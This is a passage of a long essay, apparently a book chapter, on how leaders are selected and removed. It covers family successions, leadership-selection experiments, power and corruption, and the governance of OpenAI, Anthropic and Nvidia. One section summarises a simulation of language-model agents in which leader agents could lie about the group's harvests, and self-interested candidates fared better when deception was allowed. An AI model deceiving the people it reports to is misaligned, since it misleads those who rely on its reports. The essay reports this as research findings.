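*Inside the Family Firm* (Morten Bennedsen and colleagues, 2007) gets around this problem in Denmark by using the sex of a chief executive's first child as an instrument, as Ottinger and Voigtländer used royal inbreeding. Chance decides the child's sex, but it affects who takes over. Roughly 39 percent of chief executives whose first child was a boy handed over to a relative, against 29 percent of those whose first child was a girl.

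Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that appointing a relative as chief executive cut a company's operating return on assets by at least 4 percentage points. The harm was greatest in larger companies, in fast-growing industries and in work that needed highly skilled staff. The method assumes that having a first-born son affects profits only through the succession. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, parents with sons also invested differently. Most of the companies were small and private. Still, the result fits Olson's point that a king's son is almost never the most talented person available.

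Competition for promotion can also pick the wrong people. According to the Peter principle, organisations promote people for being good at their present job until they reach one they are bad at. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue, 2019) studied this among sales workers at 131 companies.

The best salespeople were the most likely to become managers, but among new managers, those who had sold twice as much had subordinates who each sold about 7.5 percent less. People who had often shared sales with colleagues made better managers, but companies gave this too little weight when choosing managers.

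Companies may have made this choice knowingly, since the chance of promotion motivates the whole sales force, and that may be worth having some poor managers. They also relied less on sales records when the manager's job carried more responsibility. But a contest that motivates people in their present jobs can still be a bad way to choose leaders, even when nobody in it seeks power.

### Badly managed companies that survive

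If a board keeps a bad chief executive, customers can go elsewhere. But Alchian and others argued in theory that market selection works less strictly than people often assume, and productivity data support them. In his review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reported that a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity in a typical American manufacturing industry makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same labour, machines and materials. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios above five to one in China and India.

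Less productive factories are more likely to close, so markets do remove some bad managers. But the productivity gaps between factories would be much narrower if this happened quickly. Differences in prices or machine quality may also explain part of the measured gaps.

*Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, 2007) measured management more directly. Interviewers telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and scored the companies on 18 practices, such as tracking production and dealing with poor performers. The managers didn't know about the scoring, and the interviewers didn't know how profitable the companies were.

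Companies with higher management scores were more productive and profitable and more likely to survive. Very badly managed companies were more common where competition was weak and among family companies that passed control to the eldest son.

Strong companies might drive out competitors, or attract them, so this doesn't prove that competition improves management. Bloom, Van Reenen and colleagues (2015) found better evidence in English public hospitals, where the government decides which ones close. Governments avoid closing hospitals where they expect a tight election, so those areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to management. One extra rival nearby improved a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and raised survival after heart attacks by 9.7 percent. These hospitals did not face ordinary bankruptcy, so competition must have worked by putting pressure on managers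 or by changing who the managers were.

An experiment in India suggests that firms without that pressure can leave useful management methods unused. Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave free management advice to randomly chosen textile factories near Mumbai, and productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. Many owners had not known about the methods or had doubted that they would be profitable. Competition had not forced them to find out, partly because tariffs kept out foreign cloth. Well-run companies also grew slowly, because owners trusted only male relatives with senior posts and had too few of them.

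### Companies under foundation control

Some companies put a stated purpose above the interests of any owner. In Denmark, a founder can give a controlling share of a company to a foundation, which has a charter but no owners. The foundation's board usually chooses its own new members, cannot pay itself the profits, and must follow the purposes in the charter. Of all companies, these come closest to a test of running a company for a stated purpose.

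J. C. Jacobsen, who founded Carlsberg, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science. He quarrelled with his son Carl, who ran a rival brewery, and left his own brewery to the foundation when he died in 1887. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of the shares in Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, but controls the company with about 77 percent of the votes.

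Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and Caspar Rose (2004) compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those controlled by foundations performed no worse than the others. Economists might expect them to do badly, since nobody in control gains much personally from profit and no rival can buy them. Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies in Denmark borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer.

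Long survival is weaker evidence of good management than it seems, because a company that nobody can buy can't disappear in a takeover, even if it is badly run. Founders also tend to set up foundations only after they have succeeded, and the comparisons can adjust for size and industry but not for whatever made the founder successful. Nobody has yet found an event that assigns foundations to companies by chance, as the sex of a first child did for family successions. The research therefore shows that foundation control is compatible with good performance over many decades, but not that it causes good performance.

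Controlling a company to serve a purpose can also restrict it. For many years the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own more than half of Carlsberg's shares, which made it hard for the company to raise money by selling new shares. The foundation's board loosened the rule in 2007, and the next year Carlsberg and Heineken bought the brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The purchase gave Carlsberg full control of a large Russian brewer, whose business in Russia the Kremlin seized in 2023. Carlsberg might have avoided this expensive mistake under the old rule.

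Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation's board kept some distance from the people running the company. People who sit on both the foundation's board and the company's board are judging their own work.

Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, is a recent example. Its share price fell by more than half after mid-2024 as competitors gained ground in weight-loss drugs, and in May 2025 the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The foundation then wanted to change the board faster than the directors would accept. That autumn the chair and the six other independent directors stepped down, and the foundation's chair, the former Novo Nordisk chief executive Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company. A foundation can therefore remove a struggling leader quickly,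 but outside shareholders have too few votes to remove the foundation's chair if his plan fails.

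## Experiments on how leaders are chosen and what power does to them

The careers of rulers and chief executives rarely show whether a bad leader was bad before getting the job or became bad afterwards. Experimenters can separate the two because they can choose leaders by any method and assign power at random. But their leaders are usually students who lead for an hour or two.

### Leaders chosen by alphabet

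In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes* (1998), Haslam and colleagues at the Australian National University tested whether careful selection produces better leaders. They asked small groups to imagine that their plane had crashed and to rank items by how much each would help them survive. Groups scored better the closer they came to the experts' ranking. The first experiment involved 188 undergraduates. Some groups were led by the member who scored highest on a leadership questionnaire, some chose their own leader, and the rest were led by whoever came first in alphabetical order, which amounts to a random choice. The groups with alphabetical leaders did best, and those led by top scorers did worst.

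In a second experiment, with 167 people, groups whose leaders were chosen alphabetically again did best, and groups led by a top scorer did about as well as groups with no leader. Other people who read about the methods predicted that the top scorers' groups would do best. De Morree (2026) presented this comparison to a business audience in *Leadership selection methods*, using the 1998 experiments.

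Haslam and colleagues suspected that singling out one person as the best weakens the others' sense of belonging to the group and makes the chosen leader try too hard to deserve the title. The top scorers had a higher opinion of their own effectiveness than other leaders had of theirs. Members of groups with randomly chosen leaders rated their groups as less effective, according to a letter to colleagues from the University of Wollongong. So neither leaders nor followers were good judges of how well they had done.

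A repeat in Delhi offers only weak confirmation. In *(Un)easy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown*, Ahuja, Srivastava and colleagues gave a similar task to 119 women in 21 groups. Groups with randomly chosen leaders missed the experts' ranking by 82 points on average, compared with 87 for groups led by a top scorer and 86 for groups with no leader. Ahuja and colleagues treated these as 119 separate results, although everyone in a group shared one score. If each group counts once, luck alone would produce differences this large more than half the time. All three kinds of group also did worse than random ordering of the fifteen items, which would miss by about 75 points on average.

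Other experiments have found that choosing a leader can help a group. Ahuja and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Jordi Brandts and others in which elected leaders improved their group's results more than randomly chosen ones did. *Microaspects of Leadership* (Grothe, Englmaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier work, teams did better on unfamiliar analytical problems when researchers encouraged them to choose a leader. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Ranking survival items depends on pooling what everybody knows, so a dominant leader can do harm, whereas many other tasks need someone to coordinate.

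In *The strength of weak leaders* (Buechel, Klößner and colleagues, 2025), members of a team repeatedly guessed the answer to a question, and between guesses they could see only their leader's answer. Teams led by their most self-confident member did worst, while teams with a randomly chosen leader did as well as those led by their most competent member. Berno Buechel told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that the self-confident leaders had too much influence for what they knew, and that the random leaders paid more attention to their teams.

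### People who want to be in charge

Plato thought that reluctant rulers govern best. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026, reports an experiment that comes close to testing this on managers. Because a manager's good results may come from a good team, the researchers had each manager lead four different, randomly assembled teams.

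Each team consisted of a manager and two workers, who spent eight minutes on numerical, spatial and analytical problems. The team's score was its lowest score on the three kinds, so neglecting any of them lowered it. The manager decided who worked on what and could see the team's score, but had to talk to the workers to find out which kind of problem was holding it down.

All 555 participants had already taken individual tests on the same kinds of problem. Weidmann and colleagues used these to predict how each team would do:

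team score = a × manager's own test score + b × workers' average test score + remainder

The remainder is the part of a team's score that its members' individual abilities don't explain. Suppose a manager's four teams beat their predictions by 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 standard deviations. The workers changed each time, so the manager gets credit for the average, 0.4. If the remainders were 0.8, −0.7, 0.5 and −0.6, the average would be zero, and the good scores would probably be luck. Four teams are too few to judge one person precisely, but across 186 managers the method can measure how much managers differ.

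Managers differed a lot in their effect on team scores. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, or by 0.28 counting the manager's own problem-solving. Workers one standard deviation better at the problems raised it by 0.27.

Before the teams met, Weidmann and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they wanted to be a manager on a scale from 1 to 10. Managers and other team members were paid the same on average. In 20 of the 39 sessions, the people who wanted the job most got it, and in the other 19 a lottery decided. Teams whose managers had wanted the job most scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery. If the selection method made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9 percent of the time. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss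 of 0.27 to a gain of 0.02, and the estimated loss shrank to about 0.10 after adjusting for differences between the groups. Choosing the people most eager to manage almost certainly gave teams no real advantage, but the evidence that it hurt them is only suggestive.

Overconfidence may be part of the reason, since people who wanted to manage overrated their own performance more than others did. Among the volunteers, those who thought most highly of their own people skills did worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes and were also worse managers. The participants keenest to manage tended to be extraverted, willing to take risks and male.

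Among the managers picked by lottery, personality, age, sex and work experience did not reliably predict success. Scores on a reasoning test and a resource-allocation test did, though each correlation was only a little above 0.2. Weidmann and colleagues estimated that managers chosen by the resource-allocation test would be 0.7 standard deviations better than the volunteers. That estimate is based on about thirty high scorers.

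They also checked their results outside the laboratory. They found the careers of 73 of the managers on LinkedIn. Those who had managed one standard deviation better in the experiment earned 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with a typical rate of 0.25. This is weak evidence on its own, because companies often promote the wrong people. But in a South American grocery chain, the same resource-allocation test predicted how well store managers performed, and a manager one standard deviation better than average raised yearly sales by about a quarter.

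These results are about skill. The managers in the experiment earned a bonus when their teams did well, so a selfish manager had the same reason to do a good job as a well-intentioned one.

### Traits that help people rise

In 2019 Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined the results of 92 samples of people who had taken tests for psychopathic traits, such as boldness, callousness and lack of remorse. People with more of these traits were slightly more likely to become leaders (a correlation of about 0.07) and slightly less effective as leaders (about −0.04). The traits helped men slightly and counted against women.

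A correlation of 0.07 is small. If one person in ten becomes a leader, someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathic traits would have about a 13 percent chance of becoming one. But reaching the highest offices usually takes many promotions, and a slight advantage at each one can add up. The samples include few heads of state or of very large companies, so they can't show how large the combined advantage is.

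Narcissism seems to matter more. A 2015 meta-analysis by Emily Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissistic people more often become leaders, largely because they are extraverted, but on average lead no better or worse than others. Both results fit the volunteers in the manager experiment. The traits that attract people to leadership, or attract followers to them, mostly don't make them better leaders.

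### Drawing lots from a shortlist

A lottery doesn't favor people who crave power, but it can put an incompetent person in charge. To avoid this, some institutions have drawn lots among qualified candidates. From 1718 the University of Basel, where influential families had been fixing appointments, chose professors by lot from as many as three finalists, and the Coptic Church still chooses its pope this way. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020) expected the method to make overconfident leaders behave better, because they would know that luck had helped them.

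Researchers divided 864 students in Zurich into groups of six and gave everyone a general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups, the top scorer became leader. In another third, a lottery chose the leader from the top three scorers, and in the rest, a lottery chose from all six members. The leader then picked one of four ways to split money with the other five. The money was counted in units worth about 11 cents each.

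| Leader gets | Each follower gets | Group's total |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| 270 | 130 | 920 |
| 370 | 10 | 420 |

Berger and colleagues counted the last two choices as abuse of power. Leaders couldn't easily claim to have earned the extra money. When they told other students how the leaders had been chosen and how well the leaders had done on the quiz, only 4 of 56 thought a top scorer deserved either split.

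Leaders counted as overconfident if they thought they had answered more questions correctly than they had. The table shows how many leaders abused their power. The last two columns combine the paper's counts with its statistical estimates.

| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
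| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

As Berger and colleagues had predicted, overconfident leaders behaved much better when they were chosen by lottery from the top three candidates. But the other leaders behaved worse, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Berger and colleagues left the effect on other leaders for future research because their theory concerns only overconfident people, but an institution that adopted the method would get both kinds of leaders.

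Choosing leaders by lottery from a shortlist would also lose some competence. Top scorers had answered about seven more questions correctly than their followers, while leaders drawn from the shortlist had answered only about three and a half more. The lottery might still be worthwhile if nearly everyone on the shortlist for a powerful job is overconfident, and Berger and colleagues cite evidence that chief executives are more narcissistic than students. But nobody has tested the lottery on candidates for powerful jobs, and the results in the first column come from only 70 leaders.

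### What power does to conduct

The best-known experiments on whether power corrupts gave students real money to divide. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) appointed leaders and varied their power by giving them more or fewer followers and more or fewer options for dividing the money. Every 5 units that leaders took for themselves cost their followers 6, so taking more made the group poorer overall. The participants had said beforehand how a responsible leader should divide the money.

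Bendahan and colleagues explain the temptation with a simple formula. A leader who takes x gets the satisfaction

U = L + l × x − θ × max(x − n, 0)

Here L is what the leader starts with, l is the gain from each unit taken, and n is the most that the group considers fair. Each unit beyond n also causes discomfort θ. If l is 1, a leader with a θ of 1.3 stops at the fair amount, and one with a θ of 0.8 takes as much as possible. In this theory, power lowers θ, so a person who was fair as a deputy may take more than the fair amount as a boss, even though their wishes haven't changed.

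In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders made more selfish choices when they had more followers and when they had more options. In the second, with 240 participants, leaders made decisions repeatedly. Those who scored high on an honesty test behaved better at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to pick an honest leader and then remove the checks, which also worried Plato in the *Laws*.

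But part of the effect may have nothing to do with character, because leaders with more options also had more selfish ones available, and some leaders with few options might have been just as greedy if they could. Giurge and colleagues (2019), in *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?*, varied the same two kinds of power. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way about moral questions, while leaders with more options acted more selfishly. These results suggest that having more followers changes how leaders think, and that having more options lets them do what they already wanted.

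Researchers disagree about how much of leaders' misconduct comes from power and how much from the person. *Cheating at the Top* concludes that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than holding power does. If so, keeping domineering people out of office would help, but limits on leaders' discretion would work whichever explanation is right.

The evidence for testosterone's role is weaker. Bendahan and colleagues found the most corruption among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone, but 240 participants are few for a finding that depends on a combination of two factors. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that power makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic, especially in their sense of entitlement. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* reports that testosterone levels over three months, measured from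 the hair of 1,002 young adults, did not predict how they behaved in money games. Those participants held no special power over one another, so the study doesn't test the combination of power and testosterone, but it makes a general link between the hormone and greed less likely.

Other researchers have failed to replicate some related findings. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, includes the claim that standing in a powerful pose raises testosterone and makes people more willing to take risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested this with 200 people in 2015 and found neither effect, although the pose made people feel more powerful.

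### Elections among language-model agents

Researchers can put the same group of software agents under several kinds of government, which they can't do with people. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, ran 640 simulations in which agents based on language models shared a resource, as fishers share a lake. The agents harvested privately, and what they left grew back, up to a limit. Each simulation lasted six rounds unless the agents took too much and the resource ran out.

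Some simulations had no leader, and others kept one leader throughout. In the rest, four candidates wrote policy proposals before each round, and the other agents elected one of them. Each candidate had instructions to play a fixed character, from altruists who put the group first even at their own expense to competitive types who wanted to take more than everyone else. Only the leader could see what each agent had taken, and the leader could lie about it in a report to the group.

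Across all the simulations, groups with elected leaders harvested 55 percent more in total than groups without a leader, and 17 percent more than groups with a permanent one. But the average for permanent leaders combines very different results. These are the figures for eight agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions to be truthful:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Rounds survived (of 6) |
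|---|---|---|
| Permanent leader who wants the group to do well | 221 | 5.8 |
| Permanent altruist | 182 | 5.2 |
| Permanent leader who wants to do well personally | 165 | 3.2 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 |
| Elected leaders | 179 | 4.5 |
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 |

As in the earlier comparison of a permanent ruler with a competitive system, the best permanent leader outperformed the elected leaders and the worst did far worse. A gamble between the best and worst permanent leaders would beat elections only if the chance of getting the worst were below about 35 percent. In some of the other settings, though, elected leaders matched or beat the best permanent one.

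The elections worked because the agents voted for candidates who wanted the group to do well and almost never for competitive ones. Real voters have a harder job, because the candidates' characters in these experiments came from written instructions and tended to show in their proposals. Even so, self-interested candidates did better in one model when the instructions allowed deception. No agent could become corrupt, since its instructions never changed, and no leader could cancel the next election. Language models also learn from human writing, which often praises fairness, so the agents may vote the way people think voters should.

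Results in such simulations can also depend on the set-up. Faulkner and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation by Oliver Slumbers, Joel Leibo and Marco Janssen in which less altruistic leaders did better at keeping a colony alive, perhaps because they were better at making others contribute. Such a simulation, like a formal model, is most useful for showing what follows from its assumptions. It is poor evidence of how often people elect good leaders. It may be better evidence of how groups of AI agents would behave, though it used models from 2024 and 2025.

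### From an hour in the laboratory to years in office

In the Zurich experiment, the most selfish leaders gained about 18 dollars over an equal split. Heads of state are more tempted because they can gain millions, but they also face newspapers, courts and people who will remember what they did, while the students divided the money once and went home. The size of the effects in these experiments therefore tells us little about real governments. Their direction is more believable where evidence from real life is consistent with it, as it is for discretion. Brazilian mayors stole less when they could run for re-election.

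These experiments cannot show what many years in power do to a person. Any change in the students' behaviour happened within a session, whereas an autocrat may spend twenty years among people who are afraid to disagree. The sample of rulers who died in office was too small to settle whether long rule makes leaders worse. Some writers argue that secure power would make people kinder, but experiments this short cannot test that either.

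These experiments also leave out most of what makes bad leaders hard to remove. The participants couldn't change the rules for choosing the next leader, fill the group with friends or punish a critic after the session. In models where incumbents can block their own replacement, how a society first chose its leaders may matter less than whether anyone can replace them.

Almost no modern evidence on choosing leaders by lottery comes from outside the laboratory, because so few organisations do it. A Swiss popular initiative would have provided some by drawing federal judges by lot from candidates approved by an expert panel, much as Basel once chose its professors. The judges would have kept their posts until a few years after the normal retirement age, instead of needing parliament to re-elect them every six years. In November 2021, 68 percent of voters rejected the initiative.

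## AI companies as test cases

The founders of several AI companies wrote the rules for choosing the next leader, whereas the students who led groups in the laboratory could not change such rules. Many of these founders also promised that their companies would benefit humanity. Their record offers some evidence on whether a stated purpose can constrain leaders and whether anyone could remove a bad one.

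### OpenAI's four days without Sam Altman

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 its leaders added a company that could raise money from investors, but left the non-profit's board in charge of it. Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk have a similar structure, in which a Danish foundation controls the company. OpenAI's directors had a duty to a charitable purpose, and Microsoft could not vote them out even though it had committed about $13 billion.

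On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors resigned. According to their letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company collapse would be consistent with its mission. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of the directors who had removed him left.

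Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly withheld information. By her account, the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and Altman gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The two accounts are partly compatible, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety either.

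A board that wants to get rid of a bad leader has to find out about the problem, decide to act, and make the decision last:

P(removal) = P(board finds out) × P(board acts) × P(dismissal lasts)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the probabilities were 80, 50 and 25 percent, a bad leader would lose the job one time in ten. Stronger legal powers mainly raise the middle figure, but even if the board always acted, four bad leaders in five would keep the job.

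OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman but could not make his removal last. In the terms of selectorate theory, his winning coalition was his staff and investors, who could take the company's work elsewhere. If the directors had misjudged him, the employees corrected a mistake, so his return doesn't show that he was a bad leader whom nobody could remove.

### OpenAI after the restructuring

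In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued to stop the conversion, but in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it before trial. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had more influence than the lawsuit over the final terms. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

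Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks these terms are stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. She also noted that many of the foundation's directors sit on the business's board, and so oversee themselves. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the business's board.

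The foundation also owns 26 percent of the business. If a new model would add $100 billion to the company's value, halting it would cost the foundation $26 billion that it could have spent on charity. Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group, so the committee would have to overrule that decision. Outsiders can't easily tell how willing the committee is to do that, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it governs itself.

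### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They gave trustees with no financial interest in the company power over its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, sets out five classes of shares. Only one is for sale (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

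| Class | Who holds it | What the holders can decide |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Who fills most of the board's seats |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders set up | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the other board seats |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share on general matters |
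| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

Classes T, F and E give no right to profits. The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Public investors could not elect any director even if they all voted together.

On paper, the trust could have Dario Amodei, the chief executive, dismissed. Its four directors would outvote the other three, and it could replace any of the four who refused. But Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who read the filing closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust has never publicly tried to remove a founder, and it might well lose if it did, since OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023.

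The trustees choose their own successors, and the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The problem of picking a good leader has become one of picking good trustees, and Popper's warning that people in authority favour those who respond to their influence applies to both. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to judging the safety of AI. Frazier also found no explicit rule in the filing requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

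Anthropic defends its founders' control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a filing quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Their control should also protect the company from investors who care only about profit. Whitehead and Nash (2026), in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*, object that this control leaves public investors unable to hold the board to either profit or the public purpose. Delaware law doesn't help much, since it gives directors of public benefit corporations wide discretion in balancing the two and lets only shareholders sue over it.

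The plan does deal with one weakness of founder control, succession. The founders' extra votes don't pass to heirs. Once most of the founders have gone, their special share will disappear, KSL reports, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. The trust would then be the strongest power in the company. This could take decades, though, and on average companies with multiple-vote shares lose their early advantage in value within seven to nine years. In the meantime, the founders have influence even over nominations. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, is a member.

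### What a restriction cost Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of how its leaders act when sticking to a principle harms their interests. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

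On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

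Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, less than 1 percent of the $33.2 billion in revenue that the company disclosed for the first nine months of 2026. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) takes the revenue figure from an amended filing. The designation may have cost the company much more by deterring defence contractors and government agencies. But the stand may also have won customers and helped the company recruit, so a leader who cared only about the business might have made the same choice.

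The leaders also chose this restriction themselves, without the trust or the company's legal purpose having to force it on them. The dispute is therefore better evidence of their intentions than of whether the structure would bind leaders with worse ones. It is discouraging for well-intentioned leaders elsewhere, because the restriction became the government's reason for treating the company as unreliable.

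### Nvidia's eleven days without Jensen Huang

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use. It has no trust or charitable purpose, so it is a test case only for whether a board can remove a powerful founder. Jensen Huang was the largest individual shareholder (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*), but he could not choose the board on his own. He owned 13.1 percent of the company before its 1999 listing, 10.8 percent just after it and 3.58 percent in 2026, with one vote per share (程, 2026, *黄仁勋，硅谷最后的古典CEO，站在二次出局路口*).

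Huang was easier to remove than most founders of today's AI companies partly because he listed Nvidia in the 1990s, when founders rarely asked for extra votes. 程 reports that 6.4 percent of companies that went public in the United States between 1994 and mid-1997 had shares with unequal votes. In the first half of 2026 the figure was a record 36 percent, according to Whitehead and Nash.

On 8 November 2026, after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, Nvidia announced an independent investigation. Two days later the independent directors hired a former acting US attorney to run it, and on 12 November Huang resigned as chief executive and director. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement. It appointed its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and named the first chair in the company's history. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny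 after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China.

Huang soon let it be known that he would be "honored" to come back (Bond and Ruwitch, 2026, *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The board refused, but reinstated him within a week. By then Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value within weeks, and President Trump had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly" about rehiring him (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*). Investors also feared the investigations into the company, so Huang's departure did not cause all of that loss. Still, the loss was far larger than the ordinary cost of replacing a chief executive.

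The governance experts Bomey interviewed were scathing. Charles Elson said that Huang had hidden the affair from the board, which could no longer rely on what he told it. Peter Jaworski, a business ethicist at Georgetown University, asked what limits the board could still place on his behaviour. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School, quoted by Huamani and Chan, said that directors stop being independent after about eight years. Half of Nvidia's ten directors had served longer than that, three of them since 1993. Yet these directors had accepted the resignation of a man they had known for decades, and they gave way only when the share price had fallen and the president opposed them.

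The board says that Huang is the right person to lead the company and that he has returned under closer supervision. Nvidia says the investigation will continue. A committee of independent directors will oversee national security and export controls, and the company will hire a chief compliance officer. If these measures work, they will reduce Huang's discretion while leaving him in charge.

Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 percent after Huang testified at a public hearing on 3 December, 程 reports, and traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that he would lose the job again by the end of 2027 at 50 percent. That is about four times the rate at which American chief executives normally leave.

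### Who can remove whom

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, is at the other extreme from Nvidia. Only holders of its Class B shares can remove Musk from the board or his executive posts, and he owns about 91.6 percent of those shares, according to Whitehead and Nash. SpaceX also moved its legal home to Texas, where shareholders may need to own 3 percent of a company to challenge its board in court. That would be more than $50 billion of SpaceX stock.

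| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who chooses those people | Result of any public attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of the business | The OpenAI Foundation | Altman returned after four days in 2023, under the old structure |
| Anthropic | The board | The trust fills four seats and the founders' votes decide three | No attempt |
| Nvidia | The board | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Huang returned after eleven days in 2026 |
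| SpaceX | Holders of Class B shares | Musk owns about 91.6 percent of them | No attempt |

Both attempts in the table ended in a reversal, but this doesn't show that nobody can remove the head of an important AI company. These are famous cases, and a dismissed founder's return helps make a case famous. If boards forced out 100 founders, five of whom came back, and newspapers covered every return but only one in ten of the other departures, readers would hear of about fifteen cases. A third of those would be returns, although the true rate would be one in twenty. Some founders do stay out. Emad Mostaque left Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in March 2024 after an investor had pressed him to resign, and he has not returned as its chief executive.

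OpenAI and Nvidia are counterexamples to the claim that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive is enough to control one. Both boards had that right, used it and then backed down. These two cases can't show how often this happens or whether the boards were right to dismiss the chief executive.

These cases also suggest what a board would need to succeed. OpenAI's directors gave no reasons that convinced their staff. Nvidia's directors had an interim leader and a stated process, but no permanent successor. Succession planning, which reduces the harm when an ordinary chief executive leaves, might matter even more in companies whose staff and investors think one person is irreplaceable.

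### Whether a company's structure changes its conduct

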